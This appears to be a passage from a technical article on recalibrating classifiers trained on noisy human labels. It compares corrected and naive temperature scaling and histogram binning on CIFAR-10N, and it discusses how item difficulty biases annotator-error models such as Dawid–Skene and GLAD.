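Corrected temperature scaling made the model worse on MEPS, the medical data. A temperature moves all predictions either toward 0.5 or away from it, so it can't fix a model whose predictions are too high overall. An artificial example shows that this problem can come from the method rather than the noisy labels. The model started with an ECE of 11.4%, and its predictions needed both a shift and a change of scale. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 6.6% with corrected labels and did no better with the true classes. Platt scaling, which can also shift the predictions, reduced it to 1.0% with corrected labels and 0.6% with the true classes.

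The predictions also helped estimate the error rates. In the tabular experiments, a version of EM that allowed a different share of true positives in each prediction bin had a typical error of 0.017 with two annotators, the same as plain EM with three.

These experiments satisfy the method's main assumptions by construction. The simulated annotators made independent errors at rates that depended only on the original label.

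### The test on CIFAR-10N

Hanada and Futami ran a harder test with real annotators. They used the three workers' labels for each CIFAR-10N image and reduced the ten classes to two, animals and vehicles. The classifier was CLIP, a network that matches images to text. They treated CIFAR-10's official classes as the true ones and did not use them for fitting. The table gives three versions of the ECE in per cent.

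| Method | Against official classes | Against workers' labels | NC-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 2.13 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
| Naive histogram binning | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| Corrected histogram binning | 0.47 | 4.29 | 0.48 |
| Naive temperature scaling | 5.77 | 2.33 | 6.08 |
| Corrected temperature scaling | 0.56 | 4.71 | 0.42 |

Naive histogram binning matched the workers' labels almost perfectly but doubled the error against the official classes. The corrected version reduced the error against the official classes but matched the workers' labels less well. The two methods have different targets, so neither result is a failure.

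For every method, the NC-ECE was close to the ECE computed against the official classes, although the workers' errors may not satisfy the assumptions. Wei and colleagues had found that errors in CIFAR-10N depend on the image. This dependence may matter little here, however, because few pictures leave real doubt about whether they show an animal or a vehicle. The comparison with official classes is essential because the NC-ECE and the corrected methods rely on the same noise model, so their agreement alone would be weak evidence.

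### Errors that depend on the item

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits annotation error into item difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and noise that varies between labelling sessions. The Dawid–Skene model has no term for item difficulty, which can distort both its estimated error rates and the correction.

Suppose half of all scans show a fracture, and 80% of scans are easy. Annotators mislabel 2% of the easy scans and 42% of the hard ones, so their average error rate is 10%. Because mistakes cluster on the hard scans, annotators agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the three-annotator method estimates their error rate as 6.9%.

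Knowing the correct average would not solve the problem if the model's predictions are related to difficulty. The table shows the corrected labels for two groups, using the average rates a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

| | Hard scans | Easy scans |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a fracture | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Share of positive labels | 0.548 | 0.932 |
| Average corrected label | 0.56 | 1.04 |

A model that correctly predicts 0.8 for the hard group would look overconfident by 0.24, and recalibration would make its predictions worse. If every prediction group had the same mix of easy and hard scans, the average rates would be right for all of them, and the correction would work. An identical mix is unlikely in practice, since models are often less certain about items that people find hard.

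One remedy is to model difficulty explicitly. In a model known as GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−αβ)),

where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, 60% when it is 0.2, and half the time when it is 0. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) takes a related approach and assumes that an item's difficulty is connected to its features, so a classifier can help to estimate it.

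Models of annotator error need some restriction on how error rates vary between items. If every item could have any error rate, an item that 58% of annotators label positive could always be a truly positive item that the other 42% get wrong. Assuming that annotators are usually right on every item would make the true class the answer that most annotators would give, so a blurred truck that 60% of them call an automobile would count as an automobile.

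More labels per item help only in some cases. *InstanT* (2023) restates a proof that when error rates vary with the input and labels are independent given the true class, three labels per input are enough to determine the error rates, but two are not. The proof assumes we know the full distribution of label triples for an input, which a single triple does not reveal. It also requires that both classes be possible given the input. If the scan shows conclusively whether there is a fracture, all its labels come from one distribution, and we cannot tell errors from legitimate disagreement using the labels alone.

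Verified true classes for some of the items provide information that annotators' labels can't. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) warned about estimating error rates without verified classes. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, they showed that the estimates depend on the assumed relationship between the tests' errors, and that one can hardly ever tell from the data which assumption is right. In a follow-up paper, they found that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to that assumption.
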